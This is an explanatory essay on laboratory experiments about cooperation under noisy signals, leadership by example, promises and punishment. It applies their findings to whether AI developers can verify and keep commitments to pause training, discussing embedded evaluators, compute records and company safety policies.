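| High | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 0 | 0.27 |

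Earnings fell as noise increased, but more slowly than the theory predicts. As players gained experience, their earnings rose with no, low or medium noise but fell with high noise. Other students, who changed partners every round and so could not reward or punish anyone later, earned 0.42. That is not significantly different from the 0.47 earned with high noise, so playing repeatedly with the same partner hardly raised earnings when noise was high.

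Most players seemed to cooperate only if the latest number was above some cut-off. They set the cut-off lower when the signal was noisier.

### Lenient and forgiving strategies

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied errors in carrying out an intended action. Their 384 participants at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a seven in eight chance of another round. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. A computer reversed some moves at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

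The researchers call players lenient if they keep cooperating after a partner's first defection, and forgiving if they return to cooperation after retaliating. These are the results from the last four games of each session in which cooperating gave the partner 8 points:

| | No reversals | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
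| Cooperated after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Only the higher error rate measurably reduced cooperation, but it also made cooperation less profitable, which may explain part of the fall. Many participants said afterwards that they had cooperated after a first defection because they assumed it was an error.

Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, copes less well with errors. Suppose Ann and Bob both use it, and the computer changes one of Ann's moves from cooperation to defection. In the next round, Bob retaliates by defecting, while Ann cooperates because she saw him cooperate. She then retaliates for his defection while he cooperates, and they keep taking turns defecting until another error breaks the pattern. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after the partner defects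 twice in a row, so a single error does not set off this cycle.

Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how well different strategies would have done against the mix of strategies people actually used. With 8 points at stake for the partner and one move in eight reversed, the expected earnings per game were:

| Strategy | Lenient? | Forgiving? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | Yes | Yes | 29.7 |
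| Defect for good after three bad rounds in a row | Yes | No | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | No | Yes | 29.0 |
| Defect for good after one bad round | No | No | 24.0 |
| Always defect | – | – | 21.0 |

Strategies that were either lenient or forgiving avoided most of the damage from errors, and those that were both did little better. But this holds only where cooperation is worth sustaining. When cooperating gave the partner just 3 points, selfish players could not sustain it, and always defecting earned the most, 3.7 points compared with 1.5 for tit-for-two-tats.

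Leniency can also be exploited, since someone who knows that a partner plays tit-for-two-tats can defect every other round without provoking retaliation. However, few participants tried to exploit lenient partners, and the best exploitative strategy in the simulation would have earned only 0.2 percent more than tit-for-two-tats.

Kindness does not seem to explain the leniency. Participants also divided money between themselves and a stranger, and those who gave more were no more lenient. A purely selfish company could therefore have reason to overlook a rival's first apparent defection. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, and it succeeded.

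### When players see different signals

Private signals should make cooperation much harder. Suppose you believe your partner is cooperating, but you receive a signal that they defected. The signal is probably false, and your partner doesn't know you received it. If you retaliate, your partner will probably see a defection and retaliate too, so it is safer to ignore the signal. But if everyone ignored such signals, nobody would lose anything by defecting. In theory, players can sustain cooperation only by randomising in a complicated way.

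Aoyagi and colleagues tested this with 206 participants in New York, again with a 90 percent chance of another round. Participants in one group saw their partner's actual choices. Those in the other two groups saw signals of the choices that were wrong 10 percent of the time. In the public-signal group, both players saw both signals, while in the private-signal group, each player saw only the signal about the other's choice. The expected payoffs were the same in all three groups.

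In the last four games, people cooperated 46 percent of the time when they saw each other's actual choices, 58 percent with public signals and 46 percent with private signals. The difference between public and private signals was not statistically significant. People still cooperated with private signals, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some reduction in cooperation.

The most common cooperative strategies were lenient when players saw noisy signals, whether public or private, but not when they saw actual choices. In the published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) likewise conclude that people adjust their strategies in ways that reduce the damage from noise. In the working paper, players were less forgiving with private signals than with public ones, perhaps because a player who sees only one signal finds it harder to tell whether the partner is ready to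 cooperate again.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose a rival cooperates 90 percent of the time and one in eight signals about its actions is wrong. In 800 rounds, the rival cooperates 720 times and defects 80 times. Of the 720 times it cooperates, 90 look like defections. Of the 80 real defections, 70 look like defections. You see 160 apparent defections, and in 90 of them, or 56 percent, the rival actually cooperated.

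The share of apparent defections that are false depends on how often the rival cooperates. It is 12.5 percent for a rival that cooperates half the time and 93 percent for one that cooperates 99 percent of the time. Retaliating at the first apparent defection therefore makes the least sense against the rivals most likely to keep their word.

More rivals mean more false alarms. With three rivals who all cooperate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 1 − (7/8)³, or 33 percent. Over ten rounds it is 98 percent. If all four members of a group stop cooperating at the first bad signal, cooperation will almost certainly end within those ten rounds, even if nobody defects first.

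Waiting for a second bad signal about the same rival makes it much less likely that a cooperator is mistaken for a defector. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a rival cooperates in both of two rounds, and that otherwise it defects in both. If the errors are independent, only 16 percent of rivals with two bad signals are actually cooperating. But waiting gives a real defector an extra round, and even after two rounds there is a 23 percent chance that at least one signal has wrongly shown it as cooperating.

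Reacting quickly can therefore be a disadvantage. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, varied how long firms in a laboratory market had to wait before changing their output. Fast reactions normally help firms collude because a cheat profits for less time. This advantage disappeared when the price was noisy. In theory, one reason is that firms that can react quickly may punish after seeing too few signals.

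False alarms also make fines expensive. In the public goods game with 20 tokens, a player gains 12 tokens by giving nothing instead of everything. If signals are always right, a fine of 12 removes the gain. If one signal in eight is wrong, the fine has to be 16, because some defectors escape it and some contributors pay it. A player who always contributes everything then loses an average of 2 tokens per round to mistaken fines. If one signal in three is wrong, the fine has to be 36, and contributors lose an average of 12 tokens per round, their entire gain from cooperating. When players must also pay to punish one another, the group loses even more.

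### Can outsiders check a pause?

The signals AI developers get about one another are unlikely to be wrong at a fixed rate. Outsiders can see which models a company releases and what it tells the public and investors, but they generally can't see when it starts a training run or what its researchers are working on.

A model's release is a poor guide to whether a company has paused training, because the company may have trained the model long before. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two weeks after it told investors it was delaying its next pretraining run. A rival that watched only releases could have taken the release for a broken promise.

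A secret training run may leave no visible trace. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of secretly training during a pause, and outsiders would notice only one such run in ten. If they see nothing, the chance that the rival is training falls only from 10 to about 9 percent, even if they never raise a false alarm. Seeing no sign of training is therefore almost no evidence that the rival is keeping its promise.

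The blog techtrenches.dev objects that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's six-week delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to resume. The blog makes a similar complaint about the 14-day waiting rule for research with new models. Anthropic decides which work counts as exempt safety research, and it has not said that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log.

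The blog does not conclude that the delay is fake. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October said the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. This is better evidence than an essay because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. But the prospectus doesn't give the original schedule, so outsiders still can't tell whether the run would have started in November anyway.

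Amodei's answer is to use embedded evaluators, which he calls the key step in making commitments to slow down verifiable. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Amodei says Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. He also wants a law, and techtrenches.dev quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

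Evaluators could inspect the dated plans for a training run and see when it began, but this helps other developers only if they learn the results. METR was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic may have had good security or commercial reasons, but the redactions leave rivals relying on METR's judgement. Developers would solve part of this problem if they redacted technical details but published whether a run had started.

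Compute records, which log the jobs a company's chips ran and when, could provide a second check. They could reveal a large training run begun during a pause, but they would be less useful for enforcing the 14-day rule, because safety research and research on making models more capable may use the same chips in similar ways. The records would also have to cover rented chips, or a company could train on those instead.

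Cartels have made similar efforts to check on their members. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study collusion between firms that can see one another's sales but not prices. Aoyagi and colleagues cite their work as showing that makers of citric acid, lysine and vitamins worked hard to share sales figures within their cartels. Some colluding firms hired an international accounting firm to audit the reports.

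Without such checks, developers could copy the lenient players and overlook a first sign of cheating. Players in the laboratory usually lose a few points this way, but a developer could lose far more if a rival used the extra time to gain a lasting lead. Two news stories about secret training also count as only one signal if both rely on the same leak.

Developers could make a pause easier to check by promising a start date rather than a length of delay. If a developer promises not to begin pretraining before 15 January, others need only evidence of when the run began, which an evaluator or a complete set of compute records could provide. A promise to delay by six weeks can be verified only by someone who knows the original plan.

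## What happens when one party contributes first

In the standard public goods game, players don't know what the others are giving in the current round. Researchers can instead have one player, the leader, contribute first, and let the others, the followers, see the amount before they choose. The payoffs stay the same, and the leader has no power over anyone. If the game lasts one round and everyone is selfish, the followers still do best by giving nothing, and a leader who foresees this gives nothing either. Leading by example, as economists call it, works only if the leader's contribution changes what some followers want or believe.

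### How much followers give

Güth, Levati and colleagues found that groups gave more when one member went first (*Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, 2006). Yu and Kocher (2020) point out that several other experiments found a weak effect or none. Pooled results are therefore a better guide than any single experiment.

*Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) combined individual data from 14 experiments, all of which appointed leaders at random, because people who volunteer to lead may differ from everyone else. Players gave an average of 38 percent of their tokens in groups without a leader and 51 percent in groups with one, where leaders gave 60 percent and followers 48 percent. In a group of four with 20 tokens each, that would raise total contributions from about 30 tokens to 41. After adjusting for differences between the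 experiments, the effect was 11 percentage points, or about 9 tokens for that group.

Groups with a leader gave more throughout, but contributions declined with or without one. With similar adjustments, they fell by 1.2 percentage points per round without a leader and 0.7 with one, although the difference between these rates depends on a single study.

Followers usually match only part of what the leader gives. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, another meta-analysis, puts their contributions at about 79 percent of the leader's. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that each follower adds about 0.7 tokens for every extra token from the leader. The table applies their simplest estimate to the usual game with four players, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4:

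| Leader gives | Each follower gives | Leader earns | Each follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 24.2 | 25.7 |
| 20 | 15.3 | 26.4 | 31.1 |

Even a selfish leader would do best here by contributing everything. The leader loses 0.6 on each token contributed, but the three followers respond by adding about 2 tokens in total, which return 0.8 to the leader. The leader breaks even if each follower adds half a token for every token the leader contributes.

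The leader still earns less than the followers whenever it gives more than they do, because everyone receives the same amount from the common account. Economists call this the leader's curse. At the average contributions above, a leader would earn 24.3 tokens and a follower 26.7, compared with 24.5 for a player in a group without a leader. This fits Eichenseer's finding that leaders are usually no worse off than the average player in a leaderless group. Followers get most of the benefit of having a leader.

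The estimate of 0.7 may be too high. The groups stayed together, so generous followers could have encouraged their leader to give more in the next round, which would also make leaders' and followers' contributions correlate. But Eisenkopf and Kölpin cite three experiments that used the strategy method, in which followers stated in advance how they would respond to the leader. In those experiments too, followers gave more when the leader did.

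Followers also respond less in larger groups. When the leader contributes one more token, each follower contributes an estimated increase of about 0.75 tokens in groups of three, 0.68 in groups of four and 0.54 in groups of six. Only two of the 14 experiments included groups of six, so the last figure is uncertain. But if the return stays at 0.4, a leader with five followers needs only 0.3 tokens from each to break even, compared with 0.5 for a leader with three followers.

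### Reciprocating or learning from the leader

Followers may respond because they want to reciprocate. Eisenkopf and Kölpin model this by assuming that some people dislike earning either more or less than others. Such a person will contribute only if they expect few enough free riders. Suppose someone in a group of four would contribute as long as each of the other three had at most a 20 percent chance of being a free rider, which is 0.6 free riders on average. Once the leader has contributed, only two others might free ride, so the same person can accept a 30 percent chance for each.

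When only the leader knows how valuable the public good is, followers may also take a large contribution as a sign that it is worth paying for. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) tested this in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*. Leading by example raised contributions when only the leader knew the good's value, but had no effect on the total when everyone knew it.

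That result suggests that people follow in order to learn, but this motive can't explain the pooled experiments, in which leaders knew no more about the payoffs than followers did. Reciprocity probably explains much of the response there. A leader's contribution may also make followers expect the rest of the group to be more cooperative.

### Who leads and for how long

In *Who Makes a Good Leader?* (2009), Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues studied how leaders' cooperativeness and their beliefs about others affect the group. Groups did best when their leader was inclined to cooperate. Such leaders were more optimistic about their followers, but this optimism did not fully explain why they gave more than other leaders.

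Optimism matters because leaders are often conditional cooperators themselves. Gächter and Renner found that leaders give almost exactly what they expect their followers to give, so a leader whose followers give little will tend to give less too. In the pooled data, leaders and followers reduced their contributions at about the same rate. Gächter and Renner also found that followers later paid more attention to what other followers had done than to the leader's latest contribution. A leader can therefore do little to rescue a group that has started badly.

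Eichenseer concludes that only a small proportion of group members are willing to take on the burden of leading. When Güth and colleagues let groups appoint their own leaders, only a minority of groups managed to do so, although groups with leaders did much better.

The evidence on rotating the role of leader is mixed. Güth and colleagues found no significant difference between fixed and rotating leaders. In the pooled data, however, contributions were 13 to 17 percentage points lower when the role rotated. Eichenseer also finds that changing leaders often makes leadership less effective. The pooled results deserve more weight because they draw on many more groups.

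Güth and colleagues found that contributions were larger when the leader could also exclude members from the group. The power to exclude may raise contributions even without the leader's example, since Gürerk and colleagues found that rewards and punishments raised contributions more than leading by example did, and that adding a leader's example to them brought no further improvement.

### Contributing one token at a time

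A leader in these experiments has to decide how much to contribute in total before seeing any response. Levati and Zultan (2009), in *Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism*, instead let players add one token at a time to the common account by clicking. Groups of four had three minutes per round. Two "rich" members had 15 tokens each and two "poor" members had 5, so a group could contribute at most 40. Each contributed token returned 0.5 to every member. In half the groups, members saw one another's contributions as they happened, while in the others they saw them only at the end of the round.

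| | Live information | Information at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average group total | 24.9 | 19.8 |
| Players who gave nothing | 3% | 15% |
| Average contribution of a rich member | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Average contribution of a poor member | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Rounds in which a rich member gave first | 50 of 72 | 29 of 72 |

Most of the increase came from the rich members, who had more to lose by contributing a large sum that nobody matched. With live information they usually contributed first, though the same person did not lead every time.

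Players also waited longer for one another when they could see contributions live. Poor members let an average of 1.3 other players contribute between two of their own clicks when they could see this, compared with 0.6 when they couldn't. Depending on the round, players left an average of 15 to 22 seconds between contributions with live information and 4 to 9 seconds without it.

In theory, contributing in small steps should not help selfish players. A player who adds a token loses 0.5 and gets it back if someone else responds with another token. But no one responds to the last token, so a selfish player should keep it. That removes the reason to give the token before it, and so on back to the first, as in a game with a known last round. Real players contributed more than half of their tokens, although totals fell over the four rounds with or without live information.

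### Cheap and costly first moves by developers

Whether a developer gains by pausing first depends on which game it is in. In the version where benefits add up, a developer that pauses loses 2 on balance and gains 3 for each rival that follows. It therefore gains by pausing first if doing so makes each of three rivals at least 22 percentage points more likely to pause, but a selfish rival would still race.

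Going first has more effect when the benefit requires everyone to pause. Suppose four developers decide in turn and see one another's choices. Once the first three have paused, the last gets 7 by pausing and 0 by racing. The third can foresee this and pause safely, and so can the second and the first. If the other three instead decide at the same time after seeing the leader pause, each needs to think that each of its two remaining rivals is about 65 percent likely to pause. Without a leader, it would need to think that each of three rivals is 75 percent likely to pause. Going first has these effects only if nobody secretly resumes and all four agree about the danger.

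Anthropic moved first by promising to admit embedded evaluators, which required fairly little sacrifice. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. on 12 September and that Musk agreed an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Only Altman also promised to match the offer of evaluators.

A commentary on the blog thezvi argues that Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in but did not give them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies had intellectual property to protect. Followers in laboratory experiments also often give less than their leader, but they choose after the leader has contributed. OpenAI was responding to a promise, and Anthropic appears to have delivered less than it promised.

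The six-week training delay was a bigger sacrifice, and no rival has announced a matching delay. OpenAI's proposals of 30 November included no new pause, but they came only hours after Anthropic's announcement, so they don't show that OpenAI refused to follow. Rivals could have learned of the delay from Anthropic's prospectus on 26 October, but that left them only weeks to respond. A developer with no training run about to start had nothing to postpone, and outsiders could not tell if a developer had quietly postponed a run.

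These two cases fit the idea that rivals are more likely to match a step when it requires little sacrifice. But the cases also differ in another way, since OpenAI had already given outside evaluators access.

The pooled experiments offer a rough test. When each token returned 0.1 more to every player, reducing the giver's net loss by the same amount, followers gave 5 to 8 percentage points more for the same contribution by the leader. The smaller loss may explain only part of this increase, because a higher return also makes each token more useful to the group. The 8-point estimate relies on Yu and Kocher's experiment, the only one of the 14 in which returns differed between players.

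Competition for staff may also make steps that require little sacrifice easier to match. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, a rival may copy a practice such as admitting evaluators because it helps with recruitment. A training delay would have to attract a lot of talent to be worth copying for the same reason.

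However, a first step is less persuasive if it sacrifices little. After Amodei's essay, the former Trump official David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election ploy. A delay that involves a larger sacrifice is a better answer to that charge, and it could suggest that the company has seen a danger its rivals have missed. Amodei weakened that suggestion by saying no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay.

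Developers could apply the real-time experiment's approach by delaying in shorter steps. A company could postpone training for two weeks and offer another two if a rival verifiably did the same. It would then risk two weeks instead of six before learning whether anyone would follow. But players in the laboratory saw each contribution immediately, whereas a two-week delay might end before anyone had verified it.

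## Communication and promises that cannot be enforced

Players can also try to influence one another by saying what they intend to do before anyone contributes. Economists call communication cheap talk if it is free and binds nobody. In the linear public goods game, cheap talk should not matter to selfish players. Contributing still costs them money after they have promised it, so the others have no reason to believe the promise. In an assurance game, talk can help even selfish players, because they will cooperate if they are convinced that the others will.

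In social dilemma experiments, people cooperate much more when they can talk. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of experiments and found that communication significantly increased cooperation. A 2010 meta-analysis of 45 effect sizes found an average increase of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person who could talk would cooperate more than about 84 percent of the people who could not. Communication also increased cooperation more in larger groups than in smaller ones.

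By comparison, another meta-analysis, *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, puts the effect of rewards at 0.51 standard deviations and that of punishments at 0.70. These figures come from different sets of experiments, so they don't prove that talk works better than punishment.

A more direct comparison comes from research on common-pool resources, such as fisheries, where whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. *Covenants with and without a Sword*, by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, questioned the common assumption that people strongly tempted to break a commitment will keep it only if an outsider enforces it. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that isolated, anonymous people in the laboratory take too much from such a resource, but take less and earn more in total once they can talk. In a later experiment, reported in *Swords without covenants do not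 lead to self-governance*, letting players pay to punish one another increased neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource. Non-binding talk and informal agreements worked significantly better.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely rely on talk alone. The working-paper version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword* points out that fishers, irrigators and herders have often made credible commitments without an outside authority, but that they also monitor one another and penalise those who break their word.

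### Face to face, in writing or from a fixed text

The 2010 meta-analysis found a much larger effect for face-to-face discussion (1.21 standard deviations) than for written messages (0.46). *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tested three possible reasons why talking in person works so well. It may make people feel closer, let them judge how cooperative the other person is, or let them make promises they don't want to break. Talking face to face raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and about 41 of those points (74 percent) came from judging the other person. Conversation may therefore help conditional cooperators mainly by letting them judge whether the other person will cooperate.

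Written messages reveal less about the writer, but they can still raise cooperation. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) used a game between two players, A and B. If A stays out, both get $5. If A goes in, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or cooperate by taking $10 and having a die rolled for A. A then has a five in six chance of getting $12 and otherwise gets nothing. An A who gets nothing can't tell whether B took the $14 or cooperated and the roll went badly.

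| | No messages | B can write to A first |
|---|---|---|
| B cooperates | 44% | 67% |
| A goes in | 56% | 74% |
| Both | 20% | 50% |

Messages also raised the share of pairs in which both players cooperated from 8 to 31 percent in a version where staying out paid each player $7. When A wrote to B instead, B cooperated no more often than without messages. Messages seem to help when they come from the player who could later break a promise.

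These participants might have behaved well because the experimenters were watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, which was designed to remove that pressure. The results were not statistically distinguishable from the original ones.

Fixed announcements work much less well. *Promises and partner-switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2023) describes a 2010 experiment in which B could only send or withhold a ready-made promise. This affected neither what players expected nor how often B cooperated. People may put less weight on a promise that the sender did not have to write.

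### Guilt and keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain promise-keeping by guilt aversion, which means that people dislike disappointing what others expect of them. Let τ be B's estimate of how likely A thinks it is that B will cooperate. If B cooperates, A gets $10 on average, so a B who keeps the money believes he is disappointing A by 10τ dollars. If γ is how much B minds each dollar of that disappointment, B cooperates when

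14 − 10γτ < 10, which is the same as γτ > 0.4.

Suppose γ is 0.6 and B thinks A sees a 50 percent chance that he will cooperate. Keeping the money is worth 14 − 3 = 11 to B, so he keeps it. If B then makes a promise and thinks it has raised A's estimate to 80 percent, he would feel more guilt about keeping the money. Keeping it is now worth only 14 − 4.8 = 9.2, so he cooperates. A player whose γ is below 0.4 never cooperates, whatever A expects.

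As the theory predicts, those who cooperated thought that A expected more of them. When B could send messages in the $5 version, cooperators guessed on average that A put the chance of cooperation at 73 percent, while those who kept the money guessed 45 percent. But *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg 2008) points out that the causation could run the other way, because people who intend to cooperate may assume that others can predict it.

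Vanberg proposes instead that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. We can represent this by subtracting a further amount, *k*, from the value of keeping the money if B has promised to cooperate. B then cooperates when 10γτ + *k* is more than 4. A promise normally both raises τ and introduces *k*, so we can't tell from an ordinary experiment which of them changed B's behaviour.

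A third possibility is that promises change nothing and cooperative people are more likely to make them. Across Charness and Dufwenberg's two versions, 79 percent of those who made a promise cooperated, compared with 33 percent of those who made none, but people were not randomly assigned to promise. In *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, Ismayilov and Potters tested this possibility by letting some participants communicate without making promises. Ruling out promises did not reduce average trustworthiness.

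### Switching partners

Vanberg separated the two explanations by pairing some people with a partner who had received a promise from someone else. His 192 participants in Jena chatted in pairs, each sending two short messages, before they knew who would make the decision. Most promised to cooperate. The computer then picked one member of each pair to make almost the same choice as B: keep 14 euros, or take 10 and give the other person a five-in-six chance of 12.

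In half the pairs, the computer replaced the decision-maker's partner with someone from another pair. Only decision-makers knew whether this had happened, and they could read their new partner's earlier chat. A new partner who had received a promise therefore expected as much as the original partner, but the decision-maker had not made that promise. In the formula, the switch removes *k* and leaves τ almost unchanged.

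Di Bartolomeo and colleagues later used the same method with 226 students in Rome, who played Charness and Dufwenberg's original game. Only B could write messages, so only B could make promises. The table covers decision-makers who had themselves made a promise, either to their current partner or to their previous one.

| How often the decision-maker cooperated | Vanberg, messages both ways | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, messages one way |
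|---|---|---|
| Partner had the decision-maker's own promise | 73% | 74% |
| Partner had someone else's promise | 54% | 70% |
| Partner had no promise | 52% | 59% |

In Vanberg's experiment, people kept their own promises 73 percent of the time but honoured other people's only 54 percent of the time. Someone else's promise made almost no difference to how decision-makers acted, although they knew it had raised their partner's expectations. The computer chose at random which partners to switch, so the gap can't be explained by promisers being nicer people. This is good evidence that people dislike breaking their word.

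The Rome experiment found the opposite. People honoured someone else's promise almost as often as their own, and significantly more often than they cooperated with a partner who had received no promise. This result is consistent with guilt aversion.

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the two experiments studied different kinds of promise. Vanberg's participants could each promise to cooperate if the other did. This amounts to an informal agreement, which people may dislike breaking whatever the other side expects. A one-sided promise may matter mainly because of the expectations it creates. This explanation is plausible, but the games also differed in that A had already taken a risk by going in when the game was played in Rome, so B may have wanted to repay that trust. An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers and a colleague stayed close to Vanberg's game and supported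 his conclusion, so the difference between the results is unlikely to be due to chance.

People may also differ in their motives. *Guilt aversion and moral commitment* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that men were more guilt-averse than women, while moral commitment explained more of the women's choices.

### When the other person expects less

In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) changed expectations without separating the person who made the promise from the person who received it. Their 280 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a similar game, in which a decision-maker could give a recipient up to $12. After the decision-maker had written a message and the recipient had agreed to play, a random device determined whether giving would be possible. The chance was five in six with a reliable device and one in six with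 an unreliable one.

Both players knew which device they had, so a recipient who fully trusted a promise of $12 could expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. Decision-makers stated how much they would give in each case if giving turned out to be possible. Their promise and the cost of keeping it were the same in both cases, so only the recipient's expectations differed.

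Decision-makers who had made a promise gave $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. The difference was statistically significant, but small for such a large change in what recipients could expect. Those who had made no promise gave about the same with either device. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people may mind disappointing others mainly when their own promise created the expectation. They caution that people who make promises may already be more sensitive to guilt.

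These experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right. A dislike of breaking one's word probably matters more when two people have exchanged promises, and expectations matter more when only one has promised. But someone who has made no promise may do little to meet expectations that others have created.

Most of these promises concerned a few dollars or euros, and the participants would never knowingly meet again. People also keep promises in less artificial settings. In *Promises on the go* (2023), an experiment at a German cafeteria, participants received 4 euros. Of those who promised to pay back at least half, 63 percent did so, even though breaking the promise had no foreseeable cost. In a group that simply decided whether to return money, 22 percent paid some back.

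### Pledges and what people then contribute

A group can ask its members to pledge contributions and then review whether they kept their pledges. Countries do this under the Paris climate agreement, which has no penalty for missing a target. To tell whether such pledges work, researchers need to know what people pledged, what they gave, and what they would have given without a pledge.

Suppose members of a group would contribute 10 tokens each if nobody pledged anything. If they pledge 16 and still give 10, the pledges have achieved nothing. If they pledge only 12 but give 11, each member contributes one token more than they would have without pledges. A review that embarrasses people into making larger pledges could therefore look successful without raising contributions. It is more likely to help if it also compares contributions with earlier pledges, and if members then respond to what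 they learn.

The number of promises people make can be a misleading guide to how much they will cooperate. In *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) had individuals and two-person teams play a trust game like Charness and Dufwenberg's. Teams were as likely as individuals to promise to cooperate, but they consistently broke their promises.

### What makes a promise easier to break

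Vague wording removes much of the benefit. In Ederer and Stremitzer's experiment, people who promised gave 56 percent of the full amount on average, while those who sent friendly messages without a promise gave 38 percent, the same as people who sent nothing. Some of this gap may again reflect who chose to promise. Charness and Dufwenberg, however, counted any statement of intent as a promise, so even Anthropic's hedged June statement about slowing down might have qualified.

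An escape clause weakens a promise under both explanations. If A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B will use the clause, τ can't be higher than 0.5, and B cooperates out of guilt only if γ is above 0.8, instead of 0.4. If B uses the clause as written, he hasn't broken his word, so *k* no longer applies. The exact wording matters because a clause that releases a developer only after an independent evaluator confirms that a rival is racing gives it far less freedom than one it can invoke on its own judgement.

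A conditional promise also contains an exit, but the exit depends on what the other party does. There is less evidence about these promises. Participants in Ederer and Stremitzer's experiment could write whatever they liked, but none of their messages contained a conditional promise. The exchanges in Vanberg's experiment come closest to conditional promises, since each person could take the other's promise as a reason to make the same one.

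If one side breaks such an agreement, the other may feel released from it. The partner-switching experiments could not test this directly, because participants got a new partner every round. Still, Vanberg's participants became less likely to cooperate over the eight rounds. Some may have been reacting to earlier rounds that left them with nothing, even though a different person was responsible. The experimental firms that could talk rarely managed to restore high prices after an agreement collapsed.

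A promise can also lose force when someone else has to carry it out. For the switched decision-makers, a promise inherited from someone else added only 2 percentage points to cooperation when messages went both ways, but 11 when they went one way.

### When the promise belongs to a company

A company's published safety policy has several of these weaknesses. Many people, often including lawyers, help write it, so perhaps nobody regards it as a personal promise. The company can revise it, as Anthropic has done. The people who have to stop a training run may have had no part in writing the policy.

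Discussion within a company could make it less likely to keep a promise to pause. *Teams promise but do not deliver* (Nielsen et al., 2019) reports that team members who could not talk to each other kept their promises more often than individuals did. The paper's explanation is that talking to a teammate gives people support for serving themselves. Executives deciding whether a pause is still necessary will have many conversations with colleagues, some of whom will have good arguments for resuming.

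These rates matter because each developer needs to trust several others. In the game where the benefit requires all four to pause, a selfish developer should pause only if it sees at least a 42 percent chance that all three rivals will. If each rival independently keeps its promise 73 percent of the time, as Vanberg's participants did when they faced the person they had promised, that chance is 39 percent. At 54 percent, the rate for participants facing someone else's promise, it is 16 percent. We can't infer how often companies keep promises from students giving up 4 euros, but the calculation shows that a moderate drop in each developer's reliability makes it much less likely that all of them comply.

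Concern about other people's expectations is the motive most likely to carry over to a written policy. A policy is a one-sided promise, and in the Rome experiment one-sided promises had some effect even on people who had not made them. But this motive works only while outsiders expect the company to comply. Each time a company weakens its policy, outsiders have reason to expect less, and its managers have less reason to feel guilty about the next change.

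A dislike of breaking promises is more likely to restrain a chief executive who made the promise personally and is still in charge. The dislike should be stronger still if a rival has promised the same in return, as Altman did when he matched Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators. Vanberg's evidence would apply better to an exchange of promises to pause than to two separately published policies, but an exchange would also carry more antitrust risk.

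Employees may be able to strengthen either motive. Ederer and Stremitzer advise people who have received a promise to remind the promiser of what they expect. Staff who joined a developer because of its safety policy can do this in person, while the public and rival companies mostly can't. A chief executive may find it easier to revise the policy online than to explain the revision to colleagues who took the job because of that policy.

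## Punishment of those who do not contribute

In the basic public goods game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts everyone still contributing. Experimenters can also let players pay to reduce the earnings of particular group members, which economists call peer punishment. This usually raises contributions, but it is less certain to leave the group with more money, because punishment costs both the punisher and the target, and players sometimes punish contributors or take revenge.

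### Paying to reduce someone's earnings

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play the usual four-player game. After contributing, players saw what each group member had given and could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, but ten points for the same person cost 30.

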